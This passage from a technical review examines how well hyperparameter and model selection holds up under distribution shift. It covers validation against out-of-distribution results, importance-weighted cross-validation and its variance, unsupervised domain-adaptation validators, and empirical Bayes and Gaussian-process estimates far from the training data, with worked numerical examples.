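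Predicting a constant near the training average gives a squared error of about 1.15 on Amylase, far below the roughly 2.5 of the model chosen by validation, so the improvement in error was real. But a constant prediction is no use for telling good variants from bad ones. When Nagarsekar and colleagues excluded networks with more than half their units dead, the proxy's advantage shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant. They chose this exclusion rule after seeing the Amylase result, and they report the analysis with and without it.

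These candidates were all small networks that took fixed descriptions of each molecule or protein as input. On Caco2 the typical absolute error was 0.416, compared with about 0.256 for the best entry on the public leaderboard. Larger pretrained models or other ways of using curvature might rank differently.

### Small misses and a large one in medical images

Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, provide some evidence on a pretrained model. They adapted DINOv2, an image model pretrained on 142 million natural images, to outline polyps in colonoscopy images, tumours in breast ultrasound and skin lesions. They compared it with U-Nets, a standard segmentation architecture, trained from scratch. The score is the Dice coefficient, which runs from 0 for no overlap with the expert's outline to 1 for a perfect match. They made every choice on in-distribution validation data and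 only afterwards checked those choices on outside test sets, most of them from other institutions.

They examined six searches over learning rates or model capacity. In five, some other setting was better than the validation choice on at least one test set. One search covered the learning rate for a version of DINOv2 in which only the bias terms and a small output layer are trainable. These are its Dice scores on polyps:

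| Learning rate | Validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 |
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 |

The rate chosen by validation, 0.001, scores 0.009 below the best rate on CVC-ColonDB. The best rate there, 0.003, is the worst of the four on ETIS, where it scores 0.118 below the validation choice. The validation choice has the highest average score across the three outside sets.

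Five misses in six is less serious than it sounds, because each search has several test sets, which give the validation choice several chances to miss. When Kutlusan and Li trained one configuration twice with the same random seed, its outside scores differed by up to 0.013, so the loss of 0.009 could easily be noise. They conclude that the configuration that scores best on validation is not the best on every target, but they do not claim that choosing it causes a measurable loss.

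The result is different for the choice between model families, which is not among the six searches. On the breast validation images, a U-Net with residual connections scored 0.824 and the adapted DINOv2 scored 0.803, so a practitioner relying on validation would deploy the U-Net. On the two outside breast sets, the U-Net scored 0.646 and 0.598, while DINOv2 scored 0.713 and 0.705. The regret is 0.067 on the first set and 0.107 on the second, five to eight times the variation between repeated runs. The validation ranking is uncertain because the validation set had only 54 images and each score comes from a single run. Still, a practitioner could not have anticipated a gap of that size from the validation scores.

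Training one pretrained network at two learning rates probably produces models that fail on many of the same images, so a shift affects them about equally. A network pretrained on millions of other images and one trained only on 479 ultrasound scans probably share fewer of these failures, so a shift can affect them differently.

### When accuracy rises on both sides of the shift

The broadest evidence for in-distribution validation comes from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on held-out source data. On a probit scale, which stretches out accuracies near 0 and 100 per cent, the points fell close to a rising straight line. The line's R², the share of variance it explained, was at least 0.99 for several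 variants of the CIFAR-10 image benchmark and 0.98 for satellite images from later years. Changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data moved models along the line. If every candidate lies exactly on a rising line, the model with the highest source accuracy also has the highest shifted accuracy, so the regret is zero.

A close fit across a wide range of models is weaker evidence that validation can rank the good ones correctly. The line may run from barely competent classifiers to excellent ones, but a practitioner at the end of a search is comparing candidates within about a point of each other. At that scale, even slight scatter around the line can reverse their order.

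Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions. The most striking was Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images on which models are trained to detect tumours and then tested on images from a new hospital. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50 per cent, which is chance, to 95 per cent on the new one.

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks on Camelyon17, for between 1 and 10 epochs. For nearly every network, the versions with higher accuracy on the hospitals in the training data had lower accuracy on the new hospital. The pattern disappeared when they kept only the models trained for 10 epochs and plotted all ten networks together. They suggest that earlier researchers missed it by sampling models this way.

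Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns of varying strength on four of five further datasets. On two of these, the bird photographs of Waterbirds and the text dataset WildTime-arXiv, they compared the epoch that in-distribution validation would select with the epoch that was best on shifted data. Both datasets showed a clear trade-off, so early stopping by in-distribution validation picked the wrong epoch. They attribute such cases to features that are informative in the training data but misleading in the shifted data. If most photographs of one species have water in the background, a classifier that relies on the water gains accuracy on similar photographs and loses it where the backgrounds differ. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that noisy data combined with irrelevant "nuisance" features are enough to make the correlation between in-distribution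 and shifted accuracy negative.

Validation accuracy can also correlate positively with accuracy on new data overall but negatively on most of that data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained 1,800 models to detect abnormal findings in chest X-rays from four collections and tested them on a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on the first four collections and accuracy on the fifth had a correlation of 0.86. They then used an optimisation procedure to search the fifth collection for images on which the relation reversed, and found a subset of 55,000 out of 71,433 with a correlation of −0.60. On this subset, about three-quarters of the new images, models with higher validation accuracy tended to be less accurate.

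A procedure designed to find this result might find it in any dataset. Salaudeen and colleagues ruled out the simplest kind of overfitting by testing the selected images on models that had played no part in selecting them. The correlation stayed positive in random subsets and was near zero for the most frequently misclassified images, so the selected images are not simply the hard ones. The reversed subset ranged from about half of a dataset of online comments to 6 per cent of a collection of sketches. The procedure can't show whether a real deployment would consist of such images. In the X-ray data, the selected set had somewhat more patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs, so a clinic that specialises in those conditions might resemble it more closely than a general hospital would.

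Benchmarks may also understate the problem because of the shifts they contain. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable features, and show that the positive correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still had this correlation, which suggests that the unstable features in them remain useful after the shift. Such a benchmark is reassuring only if the features that will change in deployment also remain useful.

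## Can reweighting make the validation data stand for the deployment data?

A validation set from the source distribution has the wrong mix of inputs for the target distribution. Where the two overlap, practitioners can correct the mix by giving some examples more weight, as pollsters do for groups that rarely answer the phone.

Sugiyama and colleagues applied this idea to cross-validation. Their method, importance-weighted cross-validation, multiplies each held-out loss by the density ratio w(x) = q(x)/p(x) before averaging. For a model with expected loss r(x) at input x, the expected value of a weighted loss is

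∫ [q(x)/p(x)] r(x) p(x) dx = ∫ r(x) q(x) dx,

which is the target loss. Nothing in this line depends on the type of loss, the model or the training algorithm.

Reweighting depends on three assumptions. The relation of output to input must be the same in source and target, or r(x) would differ between them. The source density p(x) must be positive wherever the target density q(x) is, so that the ratio q(x)/p(x) is finite. The practitioner must also know this ratio. Sugiyama and colleagues described their setting as "weak" extrapolation, meaning prediction where training examples are scarce but not absent.

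### The first experiments

The main example fits a straight line to a wavy curve. The 150 training inputs are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the target inputs are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. The training algorithm also uses weights, raised to a power between 0 and 1, which is the hyperparameter to be chosen by validation. A power of 0 gives the ordinary fit, and a power of 1 the fully weighted fit.

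| Mean test error | Ordinary cross-validation | Weighted cross-validation | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 0.356 | 0.077 | 0.069 |
| Classification (share misclassified) | 0.132 | 0.108 | 0.090 |

In the regression, noise alone accounts for 0.0625, so weighting removed nearly all of the avoidable error. In a separate classification task, it removed a little over half.

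The gains were much smaller on real data. Sugiyama and colleagues used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people, training a classifier on one session and testing it on a later one. Weighted cross-validation beat ordinary cross-validation on three sets and tied on the other 11. The largest gain was 1.3 percentage points, or fewer than two trials in a test set of 112. But there was little room for improvement, because even the best possible power beat the unweighted classifier on only eight of the 14 sets.

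### Estimating the ratio

In practice nobody knows the density ratio, but it can be estimated from inputs alone. An engineer may know the recipes and ages of the concrete specimens in the deployment data long before anyone crushes them to measure their strength.

Sugiyama and colleagues fitted a normal distribution to each set of inputs and divided one density by the other. A more flexible method is to train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If there are n_S source inputs and n_T target inputs, and the classifier gives input x a probability c(x) of coming from the source, then Bayes' rule gives

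w(x) = (n_S / n_T) × (1 − c(x)) / c(x).

If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of source and target inputs, an input with a predicted 80 per cent probability of coming from the target gets a weight of 4.

The estimated weights are least reliable for the examples that count most. If c(x) is 0.02 the weight is 49, and if c(x) is 0.01 the weight is 99, so an error of 0.01 in the classifier's output can roughly double an example's influence. The method also requires target inputs during tuning. Lawal and colleagues cite weighted cross-validation as the unbiased option but tuned all their methods on source data alone, as they say a practitioner must before deployment.

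### How many points are the weighted points worth?

Even with a perfectly known ratio, a few heavily weighted examples can dominate the average. Suppose that the losses all have variance v and are unrelated to the weights. The weighted average Σwᵢℓᵢ / Σwᵢ then has variance vΣwᵢ² / (Σwᵢ)², while an ordinary average of n_eff losses has variance v / n_eff. Equating the two gives the effective sample size:

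n_eff = (Σwᵢ)² / Σwᵢ².

If 99 examples have a weight of 0.5 and one has a weight of 50, the 100 examples are worth about four.

Under the source, the true weights average 1, because ∫ [q(x)/p(x)] p(x) dx = ∫ q(x) dx = 1. In a large sample, n_eff is therefore about n divided by the mean squared weight. Take a standard normal source and a target of the same shape with mean m. The ratio is exp(mx − m²/2), and its mean square under the source is

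exp(−m²) × exp(2m²) = exp(m²),

so the effective fraction of the sample is exp(−m²). The last column below counts the source points beyond the target's mean, where half of the target lies.

| Shift m | Effective fraction | What 10,000 points are worth | Source points beyond m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 3,700 | 1,590 |
| 2 | 0.018 | 180 | 230 |
| 3 | 0.00012 | 1 | 13 |

With several independent features, the squared shifts add up, so a shift of half a standard deviation on each of 36 features gives m = 3. This is one reason weighting raw images or long molecular descriptions rarely works. A target wider than the source can be even worse. If both are normal and the target's variance is at least twice the source's, the mean squared weight is infinite.

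(The formula for n_eff can also be too optimistic when applied to an actual sample. At m = 3 it typically returns a few dozen instead of one, because the inputs that contribute most to the mean squared weight lie near x = 6, and a sample of 10,000 almost never contains any.)

Missing the rare, heavily weighted inputs also distorts the loss estimate. Kouw and Loog (2018), in *Effects of sampling skewness of the importance-weighted risk estimator on model selection*, drew 10,000 small validation sets from a source slightly narrower than the target. Most sets gave too low an estimate of the target loss, and a few that contained a heavily weighted point gave one that was much too high. These errors cancel on average, but a practitioner has only one validation set. With 32 points per set, the effect on the chosen penalty had nearly disappeared. However, the shift was mild, and each weighted point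 was still worth about 63 per cent of an unweighted one.

Selection can still work when the effective sample size is low. In the regression example of Sugiyama and colleagues, the 150 points had an effective sample size of about ten. Weighted cross-validation still selected well because the candidates' target errors differed enough for a rough estimate to separate them.

### Why weighting fell short on the ridge penalty

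In the 2016 ridge experiment by Kouw and Loog, weighting by the true density ratio raised the penalties chosen for wider target classes but still left them too low. The third row below shows the penalty that would be best in large samples if the target had the wider inputs but kept the source's relation between input and class. That row is not from their paper.

| Variance of each class in the target | 2 | 3 | 4 |
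|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty chosen by ordinary validation | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Penalty chosen with the true ratio | 46 | 72 | 77 |
| Best penalty if the relation had not changed | 40 | 72 | 100 |
| Best penalty on target data | 102 | 207 | 296 |

Weighting came close to the right answer for covariate shift, but partly by luck, since the mean squared weight is infinite in all three columns and the standard errors of the weighted choices are 44 to 50. The rest of the gap comes mainly from the changed relation between input and output, which no weighting of inputs can correct.

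Estimated ratios did worse than the true one. At a variance of 4, the average penalty selected was 64 with a nearest-neighbour estimate and 58 with two fitted normal distributions. Two popular methods that compute the weights without estimating either density gave 17 and −14. On the heart disease data, all four estimators gave average penalties between −15 and 44 for every pair of hospitals, far below the best penalty for most pairs. Nobody knows how much the relation between symptoms and disease differed between those hospitals, so the failure could come from the weights, from the assumption that this relation stays the same, or from both.

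### Steadier weights

Because the true weights average exactly 1, a practitioner can tell when a sample happens to contain too many heavily weighted points. Kouw, Krijthe and Loog (2017), in *Robust importance-weighted cross-validation under sample selection bias*, use this fact to steady the estimate. They replace the plain weighted average with

(1/n) Σ [wᵢℓᵢ − β(wᵢ − 1)].

The added term is a control variate, a quantity with a known mean that is correlated with the one being estimated. Its mean is zero, so it introduces no bias when β is fixed. The best β is the covariance of the weighted loss and the weight, divided by the variance of the weight. This choice multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the weighted loss and the weight. A correlation of 0.9 would remove 81 per cent of the variance. Estimating β from the same data introduces a small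 bias, which shrinks as 1/n.

Kouw, Krijthe and Loog tested the correction on 100,000 simulated datasets of 50 source points each. On average, it made almost no difference. In the tenth of datasets with the most variable weights, only the uncorrected method chose clearly worse penalties. The correction also helped when predicting high-ozone days from real weather data. However, it can't supply missing information, so the variance still diverges as the source distribution narrows, though more slowly.

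Another approach is to flatten the weights by raising them to a power below 1, which reduces variance but adds some bias. Zhang and colleagues used this to predict birth weights in 2024 from records of 2016 births, with 50 to 200 labelled examples. Fitting with full weights did worse than fitting with none at every sample size. Choosing the power by weighted cross-validation beat both, and averaging the fits from several powers did better still. With 200 examples, the squared error above that of the best method in each trial (in units of 0.01 kg²) was 0.099 with full weights, 0.088 with none, 0.070 with the chosen power and 0.051 with averaging. These differences are tiny in practice.

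The best power for the weights is sometimes zero, which leaves the data unweighted. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the linear model is correct, the unweighted fit has the lowest expected error of all the fits they consider. *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria (2025)* similarly shows that an unweighted criterion is enough for choosing among many possible input variables when the full model is correct and the shift is moderate.

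### Tuning neural networks without target labels

Most tests of weighted selection on neural networks come from domain adaptation, which trains a model on both labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. Domain adaptation methods have many hyperparameters, and there is no obvious way to set them without target labels.

*Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2019) estimates the density ratio from the network's internal features instead of the raw images. Adaptation pulls the source and target features together, so the weights vary less. The method, Deep Embedded Validation, also adds a control variate. The paper tests it on a network that learns from computer-rendered objects and has to recognise objects in real photographs.

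| How the settings were chosen | Accuracy on photographs |
|---|---|
| Unweighted source validation | 66.4% |
| Weights from a fixed pretrained network's features | 54.7% |
| Weights from the adapted features | 70.2% |
| The same with a control variate | 72.4% |
| Target labels | 72.6% |

Badly estimated weights were much worse than none, while the full method nearly matched selection with target labels.

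The argument for using features has a gap, because labels may relate to features differently in source and target even if they relate to images in the same way. For example, an adapted network could map photographs of trucks to the same region of feature space as rendered buses. The density ratio there would look unremarkable and the weighted source loss would be low, but the network would classify the trucks as buses.

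Larger tests were less favourable to reweighting. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022), in *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, scored a million saved networks from ten adaptation algorithms on 31 tasks. Plain source accuracy had the highest average rank correlation with target accuracy for six of the ten algorithms. Musgrave et al. also point out that the control variate's coefficient can become very large when the weights barely vary, because its formula divides by their variance. Rescaling the weights helped on the datasets where plain source accuracy already worked well.

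Ericsson, Li and Hospedales (2023), in *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation*, compared 15 selection criteria that need no target labels, across six adaptation algorithms and 21 shifts. They did not include Deep Embedded Validation or any other weighted loss, so their results show how well the alternatives to weighting perform. The criteria's correlations with target accuracy ranged from −0.60 to 0.65. The best-ranked criterion was the V-measure, a clustering score computed on the unlabelled target data. Models selected with it averaged 66.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 65.6 for selection by unweighted source accuracy and 69.9 for selection with target labels. An unadapted network scored 63.5, and for nine of the 15 criteria, the selected adapted models averaged less than that.

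*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) did include both importance weighting and Deep Embedded Validation. It covers images, text, tables and biomedical signals, mostly using models simpler than deep networks. Every realistic way of tuning did clearly worse than tuning with target labels. Together, these benchmarks suggest that the near-perfect selection reported in 2019 does not carry over to adaptation in general.

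### No overlap, or a changed relation

If the source covers only part of the target, the weighted average estimates the integral of r(x)q(x) over just that part. With the hard cut at 28 days, every young specimen has a true weight of zero, so every candidate's weighted loss is zero.

An estimated ratio can hide this problem. A smooth classifier trained to separate young specimens from old ones will give every young specimen some positive weight, and the largest weights will go to those aged 28 days. The weighted score then mostly measures error at 28 days. That may predict error at 90 days better than an average over all young specimens, but only if errors at the two ages are related, and the weights provide no evidence of that.

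A changed relation between inputs and target is harder to notice because the weights can show no sign of a problem, as might happen with the winter air-quality readings. Suppose a model's errors had averaged zero, and the ageing sensor then made every winter prediction 0.5 units too high. The model's mean squared error would rise by 0.25, but the weighted validation loss would not change, because every held-out reading dates from before the drift. Weighted conformal prediction, which applies these weights to prediction intervals, would also miss the drift. A few winter readings checked against a reference instrument could reveal it, but more autumn readings would not.

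## What can empirical Bayes learn about inputs beyond the training data?

Validation, weighted or not, needs labelled examples that were not used in training. Bayesian methods can choose hyperparameters without setting any aside. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over its parameters, and updates it with the data to give a posterior. The prior has its own hyperparameters, such as how far from zero the coefficients are likely to be. Empirical Bayes estimates these from the training data and then treats them as known.

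Ridge regression is a special case. If the prior for a slope is normal with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise has variance σ², the posterior mean of the slope is the ridge estimate with penalty σ²/τ². Choosing τ² is therefore another way of choosing the penalty, but τ² also affects the width of the prediction intervals.

### A score made of successive predictions

The usual criterion is the marginal likelihood. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, define it as the probability of generating the training data from a model whose parameters come at random from the prior. For outputs y, parameters w and hyperparameters θ, it is

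p(y | θ) = ∫ p(y | w) p(w | θ) dw.

It also factors into a series of predictions:

p(y | θ) = p(y₁ | θ) × p(y₂ | y₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁, θ).

Each factor of the marginal likelihood is the probability of one training output given the outputs before it. Because no output is used to predict itself, the marginal likelihood needs no validation set. *Comparing Scale Parameter Estimators for Gaussian Process Interpolation* (Naslidnyk, Kanagawa and colleagues, 2023) cites a proof by Fong and Holmes that the marginal likelihood amounts to an average of cross-validation scores over held-out sets of different sizes.

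But these predictions are all at training inputs. Suppose two models of concrete strength agree at all ages up to 28 days, and only one predicts that strength levels off after that. If no training specimen is older than 28 days, all the factors are the same for both models, so their marginal likelihoods are equal.

If an engineer sorts the specimens by age, the later factors measure how well younger specimens predict older ones. This is a kind of extrapolation, though still within the first 28 days. Sorting does not change the result, because the product of the factors is the same in every order.

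### A slope that the data barely determine

Suppose, for example, that y = wx + noise, where the true slope and the noise variance are both 1. The training data have 100 rows, half at x = 0.1 and half at x = −0.1, and the least-squares estimate of the slope is 0.8.

The sum of x² over the rows is 1, so the estimated slope has a sampling variance of 1. Under a normal prior with mean zero and variance τ², the estimate is normal with mean zero and variance τ² + 1. The marginal likelihood would be highest where τ² + 1 equals 0.8², but a variance can't be negative, so the maximum is at

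τ² = max(0, 0.8² − 1) = 0.

The table compares this choice with some larger prior variances. The intervals are 95 per cent intervals for a new observation.

| Prior variance of the slope | Marginal likelihood, relative to the maximum | Prediction at x = 0.1 | Prediction at x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 ± 1.96 | 0 ± 1.96 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.04 ± 1.96 | 2.0 ± 7.2 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.06 ± 1.97 | 3.2 ± 9.0 |
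| 100 | 0.14 | 0.08 ± 1.97 | 4.0 ± 9.9 |

A prior variance of zero fixes the slope at zero, so the prediction at x = 5 is 0 ± 1.96. The true mean there is 5, and about one new observation in 850 would fall inside the interval. With a prior variance of 1, the interval runs from −5.2 to 9.2, and the true mean is well inside it. The marginal likelihood is only 17 per cent lower with this prior than with a variance of zero.

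The estimate of τ² is zero whenever the estimated slope lies between −1 and 1, which happens in about 48 per cent of datasets.

In-distribution validation would probably not reveal the problem. On fresh rows at x = ±0.1, a prior variance of 1 gives a better average log probability than a prior variance of 0, but only by about 0.003 nats (natural-log units) per row. With 100 validation rows, the standard error of that difference is about 0.004 nats, and it would take about 640 rows for the difference to reach two standard errors. At x = 5, the difference is about 11 nats per row.

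The wider prior also has a drawback. If the true slope had been zero, empirical Bayes would often have been exactly right, and the fixed prior would have made the interval at x = 5 nearly four times wider than necessary.

More data would help here because the straight-line model is correct, so data at x = 0.1 are informative about behaviour at x = 5. With 1,000 rows at x = ±0.1, or ten rows at x = ±1, the estimate of τ² would be zero in only about 1.5 per cent of datasets.

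### Averaging over the hyperparameter

A fully Bayesian analysis puts a prior on τ² as well and averages the predictions over the posterior of τ². *A Fast and Calibrated Computer Model Emulator* (Kejzlar, Son and colleagues, 2020) describes empirical Bayes as an approximation to this average that leaves out some of the uncertainty about the hyperparameters.

Suppose τ² is equally likely beforehand to be 0, 1 or 4. Multiplying these prior probabilities by the marginal likelihoods in the table and rescaling gives posterior probabilities of 0.42, 0.34 and 0.24. The averaged prediction at x = 5 has a 95 per cent interval from about −4.5 to 9.7. Setting τ² to its most probable value, 0, gives an interval from −1.96 to 1.96.

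The averaged interval is much better, but most of its width comes from the choice of 0, 1 and 4 as the possible values. The data changed the odds between 0 and 4 by a factor of less than two. Someone who began with 90 per cent probability on τ² = 0 would still put most of their probability there after seeing the data. Averaging keeps uncertainty that maximisation discards, but it can't add information about the slope that isn't in the 100 rows.

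Kejzlar and colleagues use this sensitivity to argue for empirical Bayes. They wanted to predict physical quantities, such as the binding energies of atomic nuclei, from computationally demanding simulations. Full averaging was slow, and its results could depend heavily on priors that were hard to justify. They recommend plugging in estimates when no meaningful prior is available, and report that doing so understates uncertainty only slightly in their setting. That seems reasonable when the data determine the hyperparameters well, but in the slope example they do not.

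### Gaussian processes far from their data

Much of the research on empirical Bayes concerns Gaussian processes, which put a prior on a whole function instead of a few coefficients. Under this prior, the function's values at any set of inputs are jointly normal. A covariance function, or kernel, determines how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common choice for a single input is

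k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²).

The signal variance s² is the function's variance at any one input before any data are observed. The length-scale ℓ is the distance over which the function's values remain strongly correlated.

Let K be the matrix of covariances between the training inputs, and k(x) the list of covariances between a new input x and each training input. If the prior mean is zero and the noise variance is σ², the predictive mean and variance of the function are

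m(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

v(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The predictive mean is a weighted sum of the training outputs y, and the predictive variance is the prior variance minus the variance explained by the data. The training outputs affect the predictive variance only through the estimated hyperparameters.

Far from the data, every entry of k(x) approaches zero, so the predicted mean returns to the prior mean and the variance returns to s². Suppose the prior for concrete strength has a mean of 35 MPa and a standard deviation of 10, and a single noise-free measurement is 45. One length-scale away, the prediction is 41.1 with a standard deviation of 8.0. Three length-scales away, it is 35.1 with a standard deviation of 10.0. This is an odd forecast for old concrete, because the predicted strength falls back to the average when engineers expect it to keep rising.

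A prediction far from the training data therefore depends on three quantities. The prior mean sets its centre, the signal variance s² sets its eventual uncertainty, and the length-scale ℓ sets how quickly it approaches both with distance from the data. Data from the training region may determine these quantities poorly. *Cross Validation and Maximum Likelihood estimations of hyper-parameters of Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2013) summarises results on observations that become ever denser within a bounded region. For some common kernels, even an unlimited number of such observations can't identify s² and ℓ separately. With the one-dimensional exponential kernel, s² exp(−|x − x′|/ℓ), they identify only the ratio s²/ℓ.

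Here are two settings of that kernel with the same ratio. The entries are predictive standard deviations at various distances beyond the last training point, with no noise.

| Distance beyond the data | s² = 1, ℓ = 1 | s² = 100, ℓ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.93 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 4.26 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 9.30 |

In the limit of dense data, the choice between such settings does not affect predictions inside the region, so statisticians interested in interpolation can ignore it. At a distance of 100, however, the choice changes the width of the interval by a factor of nine.

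Small samples can also bias the estimated length-scale. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 datasets from a Gaussian process with a length-scale of 4. With fewer than 20 points per dataset, maximising the marginal likelihood overestimated the length-scale on average. If the signal variance is right, a length-scale that is too long makes the uncertainty grow too slowly beyond the data.

### Maximum likelihood or cross-validation?

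Cross-validation can estimate the same hyperparameters, so researchers have compared it with maximum marginal likelihood, usually called maximum likelihood. The simplest comparison fixes the shape of the kernel and estimates only its scale, s². Both methods then estimate s² by averaging the squared prediction errors at the training points, each divided by the variance predicted when s² = 1. Maximum likelihood predicts each point from the points before it, while leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each point from all the others.

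Bachoc tested maximum likelihood and cross-validation on simulated functions of five inputs, with about 70 training points. Maximum likelihood gave more accurate predictive variances when the kernel was right, and cross-validation gave more accurate ones when the kernel was wrong enough. But cross-validation was less robust than maximum likelihood when the training points formed a regular grid. It estimated a variance that suited predicting one grid point from the others but not predicting at inputs off the grid, so validation and deployment were mismatched even inside the training region.

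The advantage also depends on how many hyperparameters there are. On a test function with ten inputs, with a suitable kernel and a separate length-scale for each input, cross-validation had a mean squared error of 1.21 and maximum likelihood had 0.86. The predicted variances were typically off by a factor of about 4.8 with cross-validation and 2.2 with maximum likelihood.

*Asymptotic analysis of covariance parameter estimation for Gaussian processes* (Bachoc, 2014) compares maximum likelihood and cross-validation when no available kernel is correct. In large samples, maximum likelihood finds the kernel with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true process, while cross-validation finds the one with the smallest average squared prediction error. The two kernels can be very different.

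Two theoretical papers treat the true function as fixed and free of noise. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*, Karvonen and colleagues (2020) prove that estimating the scale by maximum likelihood gives considerable protection against a kernel of the wrong smoothness, because at worst the model becomes overconfident only slowly as data accumulate. Naslidnyk and colleagues study the Brownian motion kernel, min(x, x′), whose random functions are continuous but very jagged. These functions have smoothness 1/2 on the paper's scale, where a function with a well-behaved first derivative has smoothness above 1. Cross-validation can give well-calibrated intervals for true functions with smoothness up to 3/2, while maximum likelihood can do so only up to 1. In one example with smoothness 3/2, the estimated scale was 0.019 under cross-validation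 and 0.067 under maximum likelihood. Interval width grows with the square root of the scale, so the maximum-likelihood intervals were nearly twice as wide, which was more than necessary.

Naslidnyk and colleagues let the training points fill the interval on which they evaluate the predictions. Beyond the last point, the result of the comparison can be reversed. For example, if the function f(x) = x is observed at 100 evenly spaced points from 0.01 to 1, the Brownian motion kernel gives predictions between neighbouring points that lie on the straight line joining them, so they are exact. Beyond x = 1, the predictions stay at the last observed value, and their variance is the scale times the distance from 1.

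Each one-step-ahead error is 0.01, which gives a maximum-likelihood scale of 1/100. Cross-validation makes an error only when it leaves out the last point, so its scale is 1/10,000. At x = 2, where the true value is 2, the intervals are 1 ± 0.2 with maximum likelihood and 1 ± 0.02 with cross-validation. Both methods are underconfident between the training points, where the error is zero, and badly overconfident beyond them. Adding more points between 0 and 1 makes the intervals at x = 2 narrower.

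### Where the marginal likelihood selects well

The marginal likelihood can still be a good criterion. Lotfi and colleagues, who are mostly critical of it, call it the standard way to learn Gaussian process kernels and say it often does much better than cross-validation. It uses all the training data, and practitioners can use its gradient to tune many hyperparameters at once, where a grid search over validation runs would be impractical.

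The marginal likelihood also penalises needless flexibility. A model that could have produced many different datasets spreads its probability among them, so it assigns less to the one that occurred. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) describes this as a trade-off between fit and complexity, and reports that other researchers have used approximate marginal likelihoods to decide when to stop training and which batch size to use. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) uses an approximate marginal likelihood to tune neural network hyperparameters.

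This penalty can improve extrapolation. Lotfi and colleagues compare a straight line through the origin with a 100-term polynomial, using a standard normal prior for every coefficient. Both can fit data on a straight line, but the line has the higher marginal likelihood because the polynomial's extra terms also spread its predictions at the training inputs. If the true function is a line, this favors the right model, which matters because the polynomial's prior standard deviation at x = 2 is about 10³⁰. The marginal likelihood would not penalize flexibility that appears only further out.

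The penalty can also be too strong. In another experiment, Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 points from a sum of sine and cosine waves of nine frequencies, then fitted one model with three frequencies and one with nine. The nine-frequency model was correct and predicted better once it had about 50 points, but its log marginal likelihood was only 28.9, against 53.8 for the simpler model. The simpler model's marginal likelihood remained higher until there were 297 points. The prior allowed large coefficients at every frequency, so the nine-frequency model predicted the first few points poorly, and the marginal likelihood weights those early predictions as heavily as later ones. A prior that favored smaller coefficients at higher frequencies removed the conflict between marginal likelihood and predictive performance.

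Their remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the early factors and keeps only those for predictions made after the model has seen most of the data. It led to better kernels than the full marginal likelihood in two tests with a shift, one on unfamiliar handwritten characters and one on the head poses of people absent from training. But the remaining factors still measure predictions on training inputs, so it resembles in-distribution validation even more closely than the full marginal likelihood does.

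Maximising the marginal likelihood can still overfit the prior. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network as the prior mean of a Gaussian process and trained it this way. The network overfitted the training data, and the Gaussian process's predictions outside the training region were poor and overconfident. The marginal likelihood's complexity penalty does not depend on the prior mean, so it did not restrain the network.

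### Tuning the prior for future inputs

In the slope example, the same error in τ² added 0.003 nats of loss per row at x = ±0.1 and 11 nats per row at x = 5. This suggests choosing the prior by its expected loss at the deployment inputs. *Empirical Bayes Predictive Density Estimation under Covariate Shift* (Sarkar, Mukherjee and Yano, 2026) does this for data on many related units.

The model can be illustrated with tests of concrete from many suppliers. Each output is the sum of effects shared by all suppliers, u times a supplier-specific effect γ, and noise. If u is the logarithm of the concrete's age, γ adjusts how quickly that supplier's concrete hardens. The supplier effects come from one unknown distribution, which serves as the prior, and most suppliers have only one test. In future tests, u is replaced by v, which may have a different distribution.

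Ordinary empirical Bayes fits the prior to the past outputs by maximum likelihood and uses it to make predictions. Sarkar and colleagues instead choose the prior that minimises an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and predicted distributions of future outputs, averaged over the future values of v. They choose a single prior for all the future inputs.

With a completely flat prior, this divergence for one unit is approximately

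½ log(1 + v²/u²),

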